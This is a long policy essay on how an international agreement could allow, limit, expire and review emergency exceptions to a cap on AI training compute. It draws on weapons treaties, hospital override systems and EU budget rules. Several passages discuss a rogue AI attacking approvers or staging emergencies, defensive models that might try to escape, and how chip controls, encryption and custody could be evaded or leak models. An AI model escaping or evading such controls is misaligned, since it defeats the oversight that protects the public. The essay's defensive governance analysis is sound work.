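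A rogue AI might also attack the approvers' communications. If each of the four approvers were reachable with a probability of only 0.6, at least three would be available 48 per cent of the time. A training run that takes 29 days can wait for signatures. If the approvers' availability were independent from day to day, they would have a 99 per cent chance of reaching the threshold within a week. But real disruptions last longer than a day, so approvers should also be able to meet in person and send the signed file by courier.

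Waiting adds risk when the claim is false, because the applicant can ask again every day. If the approvers judged each request afresh, seven attempts would raise the chance of a wrongful unlocking from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. A refusal should therefore stand until the applicant brings new evidence.

Taking compute away from a suspected rogue AI can have a lower approval threshold than releasing more compute. Two signatures could be enough to order a data centre to pause while the technical body investigates. An unnecessary pause would waste some days of work, but staging an emergency to trigger one would unlock no extra chips. The chip's owner could block a pause order until the current ruleset expired, so the order would work best with inspectors on site.

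## Limiting what an exception unlocks

Approvers who agree to lift the limit must also decide how far to lift it. The file they sign could remove the limit from a whole data centre for a month, or it could allow one program to run once on a list of machines. A narrow grant does less damage if the applicant's claim was false, and gives an honest applicant less of a head start. It also takes longer to write and may leave out something the applicant later needs.

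### The terms of a grant

For most terms, a chip can enforce one part and people have to check the rest.

| Term | What a chip can enforce | What people must check |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | stops the run at the agreed figure | whether a smaller run would do |
| Named chips | exchanges readable data only with listed chips | whether anyone has tampered with them |
| Site | refuses to run too far from a trusted landmark | the building and the chips in it |
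| Program and data | accepts only files that match an approved fingerprint | what the files contain |
| Network isolation | limits how much data leaves the cluster | disks and laptops leaving the building |
| Observers | nothing | everything the observers are there to see |
| Recipients | encrypts the model for listed chips | who uses the results, and for what |

Approvers would not have to wait for chips that can do all this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to a data centre can often replace technical checks. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

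The limit on total FLOP should cover all work under the grant, including failed attempts. The flexHEG log counts the operations behind each model separately, so if the log were the only check, a laboratory could train several models up to the limit and keep the best. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes another kind of cap, a budget for all the computation someone does in a given period.

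A compute budget alone would be too loose a limit, because the laboratory could use it for research into better training methods. Barnett estimated the compute behind 36 such innovations, including about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. An unrestricted budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for 50,000 projects of that size, and nobody can take back the knowledge they produce. The grant should therefore set a budget and name the one run that may use it.

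To confine the run to named chips, Petrie and Aarne propose that the chips encrypt everything they send one another:

1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission. It receives a certificate with the public keys of the permitted chips and any limits on time or bandwidth.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a secret key for its own outgoing data and sends that key, in encrypted form, to the permitted chips only.
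4. The receiving chips use these keys to read the data.

An extra chip plugged into the network receives only scrambled data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring H100s would take about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5 per cent. However, every chip holds the keys of the chips that send to it, so an attacker who breaks into one chip can read the data those chips send and might forge it.

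A chip can check its location by timing a signal to a trusted landmark and back. Light can travel 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a reply within that time proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the landmark. Such measurements usually reveal only the country, but Petrie and colleagues note that using a landmark very close to the chips can make them much more precise. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location, which is a good reason to have cameras in the building as well.

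Approvers can limit which program runs by requiring the developer to declare every step in advance. The chip then checks that it performs exactly those steps, and the guarantee processor can recompute a random sample of the results. This works only if the order of the steps doesn't depend on the data. The order does depend on the data in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different pieces of input to different parts of the network, so the chip would have to check each operation as it happened. A grant can avoid this problem by requiring a simpler design. The chip can also record a hash of every file used in training, but it cannot determine what the files are for, so reviewers have to examine them before they sign.

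Isolation matters because a finished model is small enough to copy out quickly. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could transmit in 11 minutes. If the certificate limits outgoing traffic to 10 kilobits a second, enough for status messages, only 4 per cent of the model could be sent out in 30 days, though someone could still carry it out on a disk.

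Observers can search bags and notice things that logs don't record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent layers of checks, because the technical ones can probably be evaded until research improves them. Power meters can show whether the chips are doing more work than their owner has declared. Staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need hardly any new technology. A state may fear that observers will steal its methods, so Petrie and colleagues suggest letting observers read sensitive records in a controlled room and take away only what they remember.

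The last term, on recipients, should set different rules for the model and its products. A vaccine design is useful to every party and can go to all of them after a safety review, while the model that produced it stays where it is. Chips can log every device that receives a copy of the model. But Petrie and colleagues concede that chips can't detect who benefits from a computation, so the applicant should have to name its partners and customers.

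### Protective work under two weapons treaties

Drafters of arms control treaties have faced a similar problem, because people who develop vaccines and gas masks need small amounts of the weapons they are defending against. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It doesn't specify what quantities are allowed or provide for inspectors.

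The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also permits protective work. The treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, defines this as work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. But the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site adds strict limits for the most dangerous agents, which include sarin and VX:

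- A state may hold no more than one tonne of these agents at any time for all permitted purposes together, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year.
- It makes them at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of at most 100 litres that it has not set up for continuous production.
- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Medical and research laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year without declaring it, but this does not apply to protective work.
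- The state describes a new small-scale facility to the inspectors 180 days before it opens, then reports each year what it made and what it plans to make.

The limit on vessels works like a limit on computing speed, since a state that lied about its output still could not build up a large stock quickly. The yearly reports appear to be routine for a state that complies. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain submitted details of its 2024 chemical defence programme in April 2025 and declared its planned work for 2026 that August.

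The Biological Weapons Convention failed badly in the Soviet Union. At about the time the treaty took effect, the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared to produce anthrax by the tonne. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments didn't learn the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

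The American dispute was about the protective clause. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and made harmless bacteria in it, and it also planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created. Officials said all three projects were legal because their purpose was to understand a threat. Critics replied that the convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs but not weapons, and that the United States had left the projects out of its voluntary yearly declarations. The convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter, and weeks earlier the American government had rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced inspections.

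The chemical convention has a better record. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes of the main category of chemical weapons that eight states had declared. Even if each of the 193 parties held the full tonne it is allowed, the total would be less than 0.3 per cent of that amount. The OPCW (2025) reports that in 2024 it carried out 11 inspections at 11 sites for the most dangerous agents, which took about 21 inspector-days each, compared with about eight for an ordinary chemical plant.

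However, inspection did not stop Syria from cheating. It joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and gave it up, but kept part of its programme secret. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) said it had no doubt that the former Syrian government had continuously tried to mislead it. Its inspectors could investigate properly only after that government fell. By April 2026 they had visited 20 locations, and the OPCW (2026) judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of them. The convention also lets any state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another, but no state has ever done so.

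The wording of the protective clauses explains little of the difference between the Soviet and chemical cases. The Soviet programme would have broken the one-tonne rule as it broke the vaguer one, and the biological convention had no inspectors who could find out. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the two largest owners of chemical weapons had already decided to destroy most of them. The wording probably did matter in 2001. If the biological convention had set a quantity limit and required states to declare their facilities, other governments could have checked at least the germ factory against a rule instead of arguing about American intentions.

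A fixed limit on quantity also works better for chemicals than for germs, because a factory has to produce every gram of a nerve agent, whereas anyone with a vial of bacteria can grow more. Compute is like the chemical, but a trained model is like the germ because it can be copied any number of times. The total FLOP in a grant therefore limits how capable the model can become, but not how widely it is copied.

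### An exception that began large and shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests. It damages the ozone layer, so a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required developed countries to stop using it by 2005, except where the other parties agreed that the use was critical. A country had to show that farmers had no workable alternative, that they were keeping their use to a minimum, and that somebody was researching substitutes. A committee of experts reviewed the requests, and the parties then set how many tonnes each country could use each year.

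In the first year, the parties approved about 16,000 tonnes worldwide, and the United States received about 60 per cent of that. The table shows the American figures, rounded to the nearest ten tonnes.

| Year | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,750 | 9,550 |
| 2006 | 9,390 | 8,080 |
| 2007 | 7,420 | 6,750 |
| 2008 | 6,420 | 5,360 |
| 2009 | 4,960 | 4,260 |
| 2010 | 3,300 | 3,230 |
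| 2011 | 2,390 | 2,060 |
| 2012 | 1,180 | 1,020 |
| 2013 | 690 | 560 |
| 2014 | 440 | 440 |
| 2015 | 380 | 380 |
| 2016 | 230 | 230 |

At first the exemption looked like the abuse that critics of exceptions fear. In 2004, the last year before the ban, the United States could produce or import up to 30 per cent of its 1991 level. The exemption for 2005 allowed farmers to use 37 per cent, although the amount above 30 per cent had to come from existing stocks. The exemption then shrank almost to nothing, and the United States has not had one since 2016. By 2022 a few countries, including Canada and South Africa, still had exemptions, totalling less than 100 tonnes a year.

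Refusals account for only a small part of the decline. The parties never cut the American request by more than about a fifth, and in the last three years they approved nearly all of it. The requests shrank as farmers adopted other methods, and farmers probably switched faster because they had to justify every tonne again each year. Another exemption in the same treaty suggests that this pressure mattered. Countries may use unlimited methyl bromide to treat goods for quarantine without asking permission, and that use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. The comparison is imperfect because many importing countries require the treatment and substitutes are harder to find.

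For compute, better training methods could serve as the substitutes, since they let a smaller run achieve the same result. An applicant who repeats the request a year later should have to explain why the methods have not improved.

The protocol also has an emergency rule that approvers could copy. In an emergency, a country may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide simply by notifying the treaty's secretariat, and experts examine the case afterwards. Twenty tonnes was about 0.2 per cent of the first American exemption, so a false claim could do little harm. But mistakes with methyl bromide are in one respect much easier to recover from than mistakes with AI, because the gas breaks down in the atmosphere in about a year.

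### The model that remains

A model trained under an exception outlasts the emergency, and how much this matters depends on how far the training run exceeded the limit. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with twice the permitted compute keeps its lead over models trained within the limit for less than eight months, but one trained with a hundred times as much keeps it for more than four years. The lead lasts longer if the parties lower the limit in the meantime. A model that helps design dangerous viruses remains dangerous even after everyone is allowed to train one like it.

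The parties could require the owner to delete the model. If it exists only in encrypted form on listed chips, the chips can delete it by erasing their keys, and Petrie and colleagues describe logs that could prove the model never left them. Deletion fails if even one copy leaked earlier. The owner also keeps the program, the data and everything the staff learned, and may have used the model's answers to train a smaller model that imitates it. Deletion can also come too early. A laboratory that had erased its model in the first summer of COVID-19 would have had to request a new exception when Omicron appeared.

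Under joint custody, the owner keeps the encrypted model but cannot open it alone. The parties split the key into, for example, five shares, any three of which can unlock the model. The arrangement fails if three custodians conspire, or if three refuse to cooperate or lose their shares, leaving too few shares to open the model. It also protects the model only in storage, because once the custodians unlock it, the computer that runs it holds a readable copy.

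Controlled chips can protect the model while it runs because they output only its answers, and Anthropic has published design principles for a commercial service of this type. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a model may require breaking into only one chip, whereas training an illegal one requires breaking into many. If each chip independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one chip holding the model is compromised would be 86 per cent with 2,000 chips and 5 per cent with 50. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, but the advantage of using few chips does not depend on it. Controlled chips also cannot stop a user from collecting enough answers to train an imitation.

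Sharing the model with all parties removes the head start, and with it much of a rival's reason to fear the exception. But if five states each ran the model on 50 chips, the chance of a leak in a year would rise from 5 to 22 per cent, and any of those states could misuse the model. Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a state runs another's model on its own controlled chips and can use it privately, but cannot copy or change it or remove its safeguards. They would make this access irrevocable so that the recipient can rely on it, but the parties could then no longer delete the model after the emergency.

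The best choice for a biological model seems to be to run it on a small number of controlled chips, keep the stored copy in joint custody, and share its products with everyone. A general-purpose model trained in a defensive run should have the same protections during the conflict and a firm commitment to delete it afterwards, because the lead it gives lasts for years and its owner has the most to gain from keeping it.

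### A grant for the pandemic laboratories

For the laboratories' run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, the grant could read as follows:

1. **Amount.** The laboratories may carry out one training run. Everything they compute under the grant, including repeated work after a breakdown, may come to at most 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. **Chips.** They may use 2,000 H100s from an attached list of 2,040. The other 40 are spares. The permission lapses after 35 days.
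3. **Site.** All the chips must be in one data centre, with a trusted landmark inside it.
4. **Program and data.** The chips may run only the attached program, which trains a model of at most 40 billion parameters. It may read only the attached collection of genomes and proteins.
5. **Network.** The laboratories load the data before the run starts. Outgoing traffic may then not exceed 10 kilobits a second.
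6. **Observers.** Two approvers other than the applicant's government each send an observer, and the health authorities send a third. Any observer may pause the run for 24 hours.
7. **Recipients.** After the run, the model may operate only on 50 listed chips in the same building. The laboratories send vaccine and drug designs to all parties after a safety review.
8. **Custody.** Five parties hold shares of the key to the stored copy, and any three can open it. The laboratories erase all other copies when the training ends.

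Several of these terms back each other up. The list of chips and the 35-day limit would still keep the total to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the chips' usual speed, or 6 × 10^24 at their rated peak, even if somebody disabled the count of operations. The fourth term depends most on people. The collection could contain more than eight trillion letters, too many for anyone to read, but reviewers can use a computer to compare them with public databases and then examine by hand whatever does not match.

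The grant still lets the laboratories respond to new variants, since the 50 chips could adapt the model to a million genomes in four days. It makes work harder for scientists elsewhere, who would have to send their questions to the laboratories instead of downloading the model. The laboratories would need new signatures to correct a serious error in the program, so they should test it at a small scale before they apply.

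The paperwork for an exception must not take longer than the run it allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 30 days' notice before a state sends any of the most dangerous agents to another state. A paragraph added later lets a state send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes if it notifies the inspectors by the time of the transfer. The laboratories could likewise be allowed to make small changes, such as replacing a broken chip with one that is not on the list, if they give notice by the time of the change.

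### What the same terms would do to a defence against a rogue AI

A defensive run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would need protection even more, but its developers could not work under all of the same terms. The first obstacle would be the fixed program, because developers fighting an opponent that changes its methods will want to change their own. Ten changes that each took two days to sign would add 20 days to a 29-day run. Approvers could instead sign a set of permitted operations, which the developers could combine as they liked while the chips recorded what was run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of these records every second, too much for each chip to keep a full copy, so the chips would have to check the records jointly.

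A fixed collection of data would not work either, because models become good at security by practising on software, which creates new data throughout the run. The approvers would have to approve the practice exercises instead, and they could predict less from these about what the model will learn.

Network isolation would hinder the defenders too, because their model could not watch a live attack. They should accept this during training, because a defensive model might try to escape, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Staff could bring in recordings of the attack on disks that then stay in the building.

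Restricting the run to one site gives the rogue AI a single target, such as the data centre's power supply. Spreading the run over three sites would make it harder to stop, but the connections between them would have to be fast enough for training, and therefore fast enough to copy the model out. Publishing the grant would also help the rogue AI. The approvers could publish only a hash of the document at first and the text later, so that everybody could check that nobody had altered it.

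The total compute is hard to set in advance because nobody knows how capable the model has to be. Approvers could release the compute in stages, starting with 10^25 FLOP, which would take about three days. Before approving the next stage, they would test whether the model can already do the job and whether it has started to evade its restrictions. Each pause takes time, but it gives them some evidence about the risk that the defensive model itself escapes.

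The list of recipients causes the hardest conflict. If each of the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing ran the new model on 16 chips, the model would be on 3,200 chips. At the earlier rate of 0.1 per cent per chip per year, the chance of a leak within a year would be 96 per cent. The model could stay in one place if defenders sent in their software and received patches in return. That would work for finding and repairing flaws, but not for a program that hunts the rogue AI across the internet, which has to run on machines that nobody can list beforehand. The approvers would have to give up both isolation and control over the copies to permit such a program.

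## Ending the exception and reviewing its use

Even a narrow grant can become a permanent exception if approvers renew it every month, so an agreement needs a rule for how each grant ends. Someone also has to check afterwards whether the emergency was real, because approvers often have to decide in the first days with little evidence.

### Permissions that expire by themselves

A flexHEG ruleset contains its own expiry date, and a grant could too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last only a month, so that engineers can correct mistakes quickly. When a grant expires, the chips should return to the ordinary limit instead of locking, since the laboratories still need them for permitted work. The grant should also end as soon as the run has used its allotted FLOP, so that an owner who slowed the chip's clock to delay the expiry would gain no extra compute.

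A grant must not work again after it expires. Aarne and Petrie warn that if owners can return to an earlier ruleset, a state could prove that it had installed the latest rules and then secretly go back to looser ones. They generally assume that the devices will prevent this. To stop a grant from being reused, each chip would have to remember the serial number of every grant it had used, even after losing power.

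Australia's national system of online medical records has an emergency permission that ends automatically. A clinic can override a patient's privacy settings in an emergency, but only for five days, according to guidance from the country's privacy regulator (OAIC, 2024). The patient's own settings then apply again.

Approvers could also divide a grant into weekly permissions. The 2,000 H100s in the pandemic example perform about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP a week. If investigators proved on day 10 that the claim was false, the chips would stop when the second permission expired on day 14. They would have performed 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 that the applicant could have used legally without an exception. A technical body should sign the weekly permissions, because approvers who had to sign five times would have five chances to demand something in return.

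### Who has to act for the exception to continue

An exception without an end date lasts until enough parties vote to end it. Suppose ending it takes four votes out of five, and the state that benefits always votes to keep it. If each of the other four is as likely to want it to end as to continue, all four agree to end it 6 per cent of the time, so it continues 94 per cent of the time. If the exception instead expires unless three of those four sign a renewal, it continues 31 per cent of the time, even though the parties' preferences are the same.

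An expiry date achieves little if the party that benefits from an exception can renew it alone. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency over the Mexican border, and Donald Trump vetoed both resolutions.

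Requiring a separate body to vote on extensions gives better but incomplete protection. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament had to approve each extension of the state of emergency, and it approved six in two years. By the time the emergency ended, a new law had made several of its powers permanent.

Approvers could make each renewal harder to get than the last. The table again assumes that each of the four approvers other than the applicant signs a true request with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1.

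| Stage | Signatures needed from the other four | True request passes at the first attempt | False request passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 2 | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| First renewal | 3 | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| Second renewal | 4 | 65.6% | 0.01% |

The last row is less harsh on an honest applicant than it looks, because a renewal is less urgent than a first grant. If the applicant asks a week before the grant expires, an approver who can't be reached on the first day can still sign in time. The greater danger is that a single approver can block the renewal and demand concessions in return for its signature. Negotiators who fear this could cap the requirement at three signatures and reduce the compute with each renewal instead. The WTO has a similar rule for emergency tariffs, which a government must loosen at regular intervals and, in most cases, can keep for no more than eight years.

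Making renewals harder to obtain also encourages the parties to amend the general limit. After several months they have had time to negotiate an amendment, and a need that still exists is no longer exceptional, so the general limit should account for it.

A total allowance would restrict repeated first grants. Suppose each state may use at most 6 × 10^24 FLOP under emergency grants in any five-year period. That covers two runs like the pandemic laboratories', with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to spare. If emergencies occur in one year out of ten, the chance of three or more in five years is under 1 per cent. With the three-year wait considered earlier, the chance of a second emergency during the wait was 27 per cent, so an allowance is much less likely to deny an honest state the compute it needs in an emergency.

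A five-year allowance also helps dishonest governments. There would be no emergency in 59 per cent of five-year periods, and a government might be tempted to use the allowance anyway. The period should at least be a rolling one, in which each grant counts for five years from its own date. If unused compute lapsed on a fixed date, governments would rush to claim emergencies just before it. A defensive run of 10^26 FLOP would need a separate allowance because it would take more than sixteen times the compute this one provides.

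### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have used emergency overrides for decades. Their record systems restrict which patients' files each employee may open, but a doctor with an unconscious patient cannot wait for an administrator to grant access. Many systems therefore let staff override the restriction if they state a reason and accept that somebody may review the override later. Engineers call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm.

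Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of one such system in Norway. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. In March 2006, staff in the Central Norway health region used overrides to open about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients' records, and 43 per cent of users used at least one. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives similar figures of about half of the records and 45 per cent of users.

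Checking overrides afterwards was of little use at that volume. Staff logged more than 295,000 in the month, or about 9,500 a day. If each review took two minutes, the region would have needed 40 people doing only this work for eight hours a day, including weekends. Many of the stated reasons were also too vague to check.

Patients move between departments in ways that are hard to predict, so the ordinary rules often locked out people who were treating them. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that staff were snooping. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, surveyed users and administrators in Norway eight years later and found that they still needed the overrides extensively to keep patients safe. Nobody was systematically following up the logs. One improvement that emerged from his survey was to make the overrides easier to use.

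Emergency access is rare in Australia's system, where the ordinary rule fits better. Any provider involved in a patient's care can open the record by default, and by June 2019 only 0.1 per cent of records had a code restricting which organisations could see them. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that emergency access made up only about 0.1 per cent of all uses. Monthly emergency uses rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, although many more people had records by then. Only 8.2 per cent of emergency uses involved a record with any restriction to override. Most of the others were probably mistakes by staff who did not understand the function.

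Checking was weak even at this small scale. The agency in charge asked for a written explanation of every use, but some providers never replied. Some of the replies suggested that the provider might have broken the law, but neither the agency nor the providers had reported this to the regulator.

The regulator later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that, according to the central log, had used emergency access in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65 per cent of respondents believed they had not used it, and only 37 respondents gave the right number of uses. Only 28 per cent said they recorded each use. Almost half of the 89 with a written policy on keeping such records said they did not keep them. The users' own records were therefore of very little use, and the automatic log was reliable enough to show how much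 they missed.

There is some evidence that quick review changes behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large American medical centre who had opened records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night, saying it had noticed. Over the seven-month trial, 2 per cent of this group did it again, compared with 40 per cent of those who received no email. The centre punished nobody until the trial was over.

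The trial covered ordinary snooping rather than emergency overrides, and one of the three authors works for Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting snooping. An email also won't stop a government that has planned a false claim for months. But the result suggests the speed and certainty of review matter more than the size of the punishment, at least for people who have drifted into bad habits.

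### Budget rules with an escape clause

Governments have lawyers and time to plan, so they use escape clauses differently from hospital staff. The European Union limits its members' budget deficits to 3 per cent of national output and their public debt to 60 per cent. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, finance ministers activated the rules' general escape clause for the first time, which let all members depart from their normal budget paths.

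The EU's pandemic exception to its budget rules had no set end date. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to decide when to end it mainly by whether economic output had returned to its pre-pandemic level, which happened around the end of that year. The Commission planned to end the exception after 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices rose, so it kept the exception in place through 2023, partly for a reason unrelated to the pandemic. In July 2024, after the exception had ended, the member states opened formal deficit procedures against seven countries.

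New budget rules in 2024 added the missing end date. The general clause now lasts one year unless ministers vote to extend it. The rules also contain a national clause for a single country that faces exceptional circumstances outside its control.

In 2025 the Commission invited members to use the national clause together to pay for defence. Each could exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of national output a year from 2025 until the end of 2028. In July ministers approved this for Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia, and in October for Germany. France, Italy and Spain did not take part that year.

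A clause for exceptional national circumstances became a four-year programme for most members. The Russian threat was real, and the permission had a ceiling and an end date from the start. But most of these governments expect to spend more on defence well after 2028. Openly changing the rule would have been a more honest way to meet a lasting need, though much harder to agree on. If states come to regard rivalry in AI as a permanent emergency, drafters of a compute limit should expect them to be tempted to rely on its exceptions instead of changing the limit.

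### Suspending human rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must notify the other parties, give its reasons and notify them again when the suspension ends. It does not need anyone's approval, and the treaty does not limit how long the suspension can last.

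Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, studied such suspensions between 1976 and 2007. They found that stable democracies and governments whose courts could check the executive were the most likely to declare one formally. They argue that a formal suspension gives a government time and legal protection against voters, courts and interest groups. A dictator needs little of that protection and can violate rights without announcing it.

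Some countries have stayed under emergency rule for a long time. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 and has renewed it ever since. When it joined the covenant in 1991, it notified the other parties that it was suspending some of its obligations, and the suspension was still in force decades later.

The number of formal requests is a poor measure of abuse. A state that files many requests may be abusing the exception, or it may be one of the few that follow the procedure. If requests under a compute agreement suddenly stopped, approvers would have to ask whether emergencies had become rarer or whether states had found chips they could use without permission.

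### What reviewers can see, and when

Compute approvers might receive a few requests a year, compared with thousands a day at the Norwegian hospitals, so they could review every grant in full.

The reviewers should not be the approvers who signed, because those governments would be judging their own decision. With five approvers, one applicant and two signers, two governments remain, and the technical body could do most of the work for them. A workable timetable might be:

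1. **Within two days** of the grant's end, the chips' signed operation counts go to all approvers, along with the list of chips that took part and the amount of data that left the cluster.
2. **Within 30 days**, inspectors examine the full logs on the applicant's premises. At 26 gigabytes per chip for a month, 2,000 chips produce about 52 terabytes, so computers would do the first search and inspectors would check a sample in detail.
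3. **Within 90 days**, the reviewers report to all parties. They publish the report except for trade secrets and dangerous biological details.

The applicant should have to keep the logs for the whole five years in which the grant counts against its allowance, in case new evidence appears.

Reviewers can use these logs to establish whether the applicant kept to the terms, but not whether there was an emergency. For that, they need patient records and virus samples, or the victim's logs after a cyberattack, and they should compare this evidence with the reasons in the original request. The request must therefore contain statements that somebody can later prove wrong, such as "Three laboratories confirmed the virus on these dates", rather than general claims such as "urgent public health need".

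### What a false claim should cost

A review that has no consequences will not deter anyone, but states are bad at punishing each other. The European Union has never fined a member for an excessive deficit. In 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action to reduce their deficits, then set both fines at zero. They did fine Spain €18.9 million in 2015 and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 for misreporting regional budget figures. These fines were small, but the offences were narrow and easy to prove, which is a reason for a compute agreement to penalise false statements rather than base penalties on whether the emergency was serious enough.

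**Loss of future allowance** is the easiest consequence to apply, because the approvers only have to refuse to sign. But it hurts only a state that expects to need an exception again, and it could deprive innocent people of help in a real pandemic. In that case, another country's laboratories should be allowed to do the run for them.

**Equal compute for the other parties** follows the practice in trade. Rosendorff and Milner explain that a government using the WTO's escape clause must offset the harm, for example by lowering another trade barrier, or face equivalent barriers abroad. For compute, this would remove the offender's head start by letting four other states train a forbidden model too. Each of those states, including the two doing the review, would also benefit from a guilty verdict. A better version would take the compensation from the offender's existing computing power. For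 example, the offender could lend its 2,000 chips to the other parties for 30 days of permitted work, which would not create more dangerous models.

Publishing the results works best as a condition of every exception granted. An honest applicant who wants a vaccine loses little by sharing the designs with all parties, but a state seeking a secret advantage would lose most of it. The condition therefore discourages false claims before anyone has to prove them false.

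**Suspending voting rights** has a precedent at the United Nations, where a member that owes two years' contributions normally loses its vote in the General Assembly. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 and regained it the same month after paying. The rule works because anyone can look up the amount owed and the member can quickly regain its vote by paying. Under a compute agreement, the chips would have to temporarily ignore the offender's signature. The parties would need to build this in from the start, since an offender with a veto would be unlikely to agree to it later. They would also need strong proof before using it, or a group of allies could suspend an innocent rival.

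No penalty can be very heavy, because a state can leave the agreement to avoid it. In the earlier example, a government gained 6 from a model that stayed useful for three years and would lose 8 by leaving. The heaviest workable penalty is therefore about 8, and even that deters false claims only if the review catches more than three in four of them.

Severe penalties can also make the agreement less stable. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a state benefits from secretly breaking the limit if its chance of winning the race is above 74 per cent. If a penalty cut the value of cooperation by a fifth for the punished state, that threshold would fall to 59 per cent. The state would then have more reason to cheat again, this time without requesting an exception. Penalties should therefore be short, and the state should know exactly how to end them.

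### When fear of punishment stops an honest request

In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and their government reported it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. A country that expects such treatment may delay reporting the next variant.

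A compute applicant could make the same calculation. Suppose the extra compute is worth 1 to a government in a real but modest emergency, the penalty is 8, and the review wrongly condemns one honest applicant in five. The expected penalty is 1.6, which is more than the compute is worth, so the government doesn't ask. In a severe emergency, where the compute is worth 10, it asks anyway. Fear of punishment therefore mostly deters requests with small benefits, some of which approvers should refuse anyway because the benefit wouldn't justify the work of checking them.

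Officials have a personal incentive not to request an exception. They may lose their careers if they request one and turn out to be wrong, but they are unlikely to be blamed if they never ask and a vaccine arrives late as a result.

The best remedy is to punish deception but not honest error, so the review should not count a mistaken forecast against an applicant that disclosed its doubts along with its evidence. If that cut wrongful findings from one in five to one in fifty, the expected penalty in the modest emergency would fall to 0.16, and the government would ask for the exception. American aviation works on a similar principle. Pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and regulators learn about dangers they would otherwise miss.

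This protects some liars, who will claim that they were mistaken. That seems worth accepting for a specialised biological model, but for a general-purpose model, approvers may prefer to lose a few honest requests instead.

### Signs that the exception is becoming routine

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Several grants in one year | one emergency affects many states | count emergencies as well as grants |
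| Repeated renewals, or a new reason at each renewal | the crisis has changed | require a new request with new evidence |
| A growing share of all training compute | the limit has become too low for ordinary work | renegotiate the limit |
| Plans that predate the emergency | sensible preparation | check what the earlier plans were for |
| Requests for work that the limit already allows | applicants don't understand the rules | explain them and refuse the grant |

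Approvers can estimate in advance how often to expect requests. If each of five states has an independent 5 per cent chance of an emergency in any year, three of them will have one in the same year less than once in 800 years on average. Three requests in one year for unrelated emergencies would therefore be a strong reason to re-examine all three, unlike requests prompted by a shared emergency such as a pandemic.

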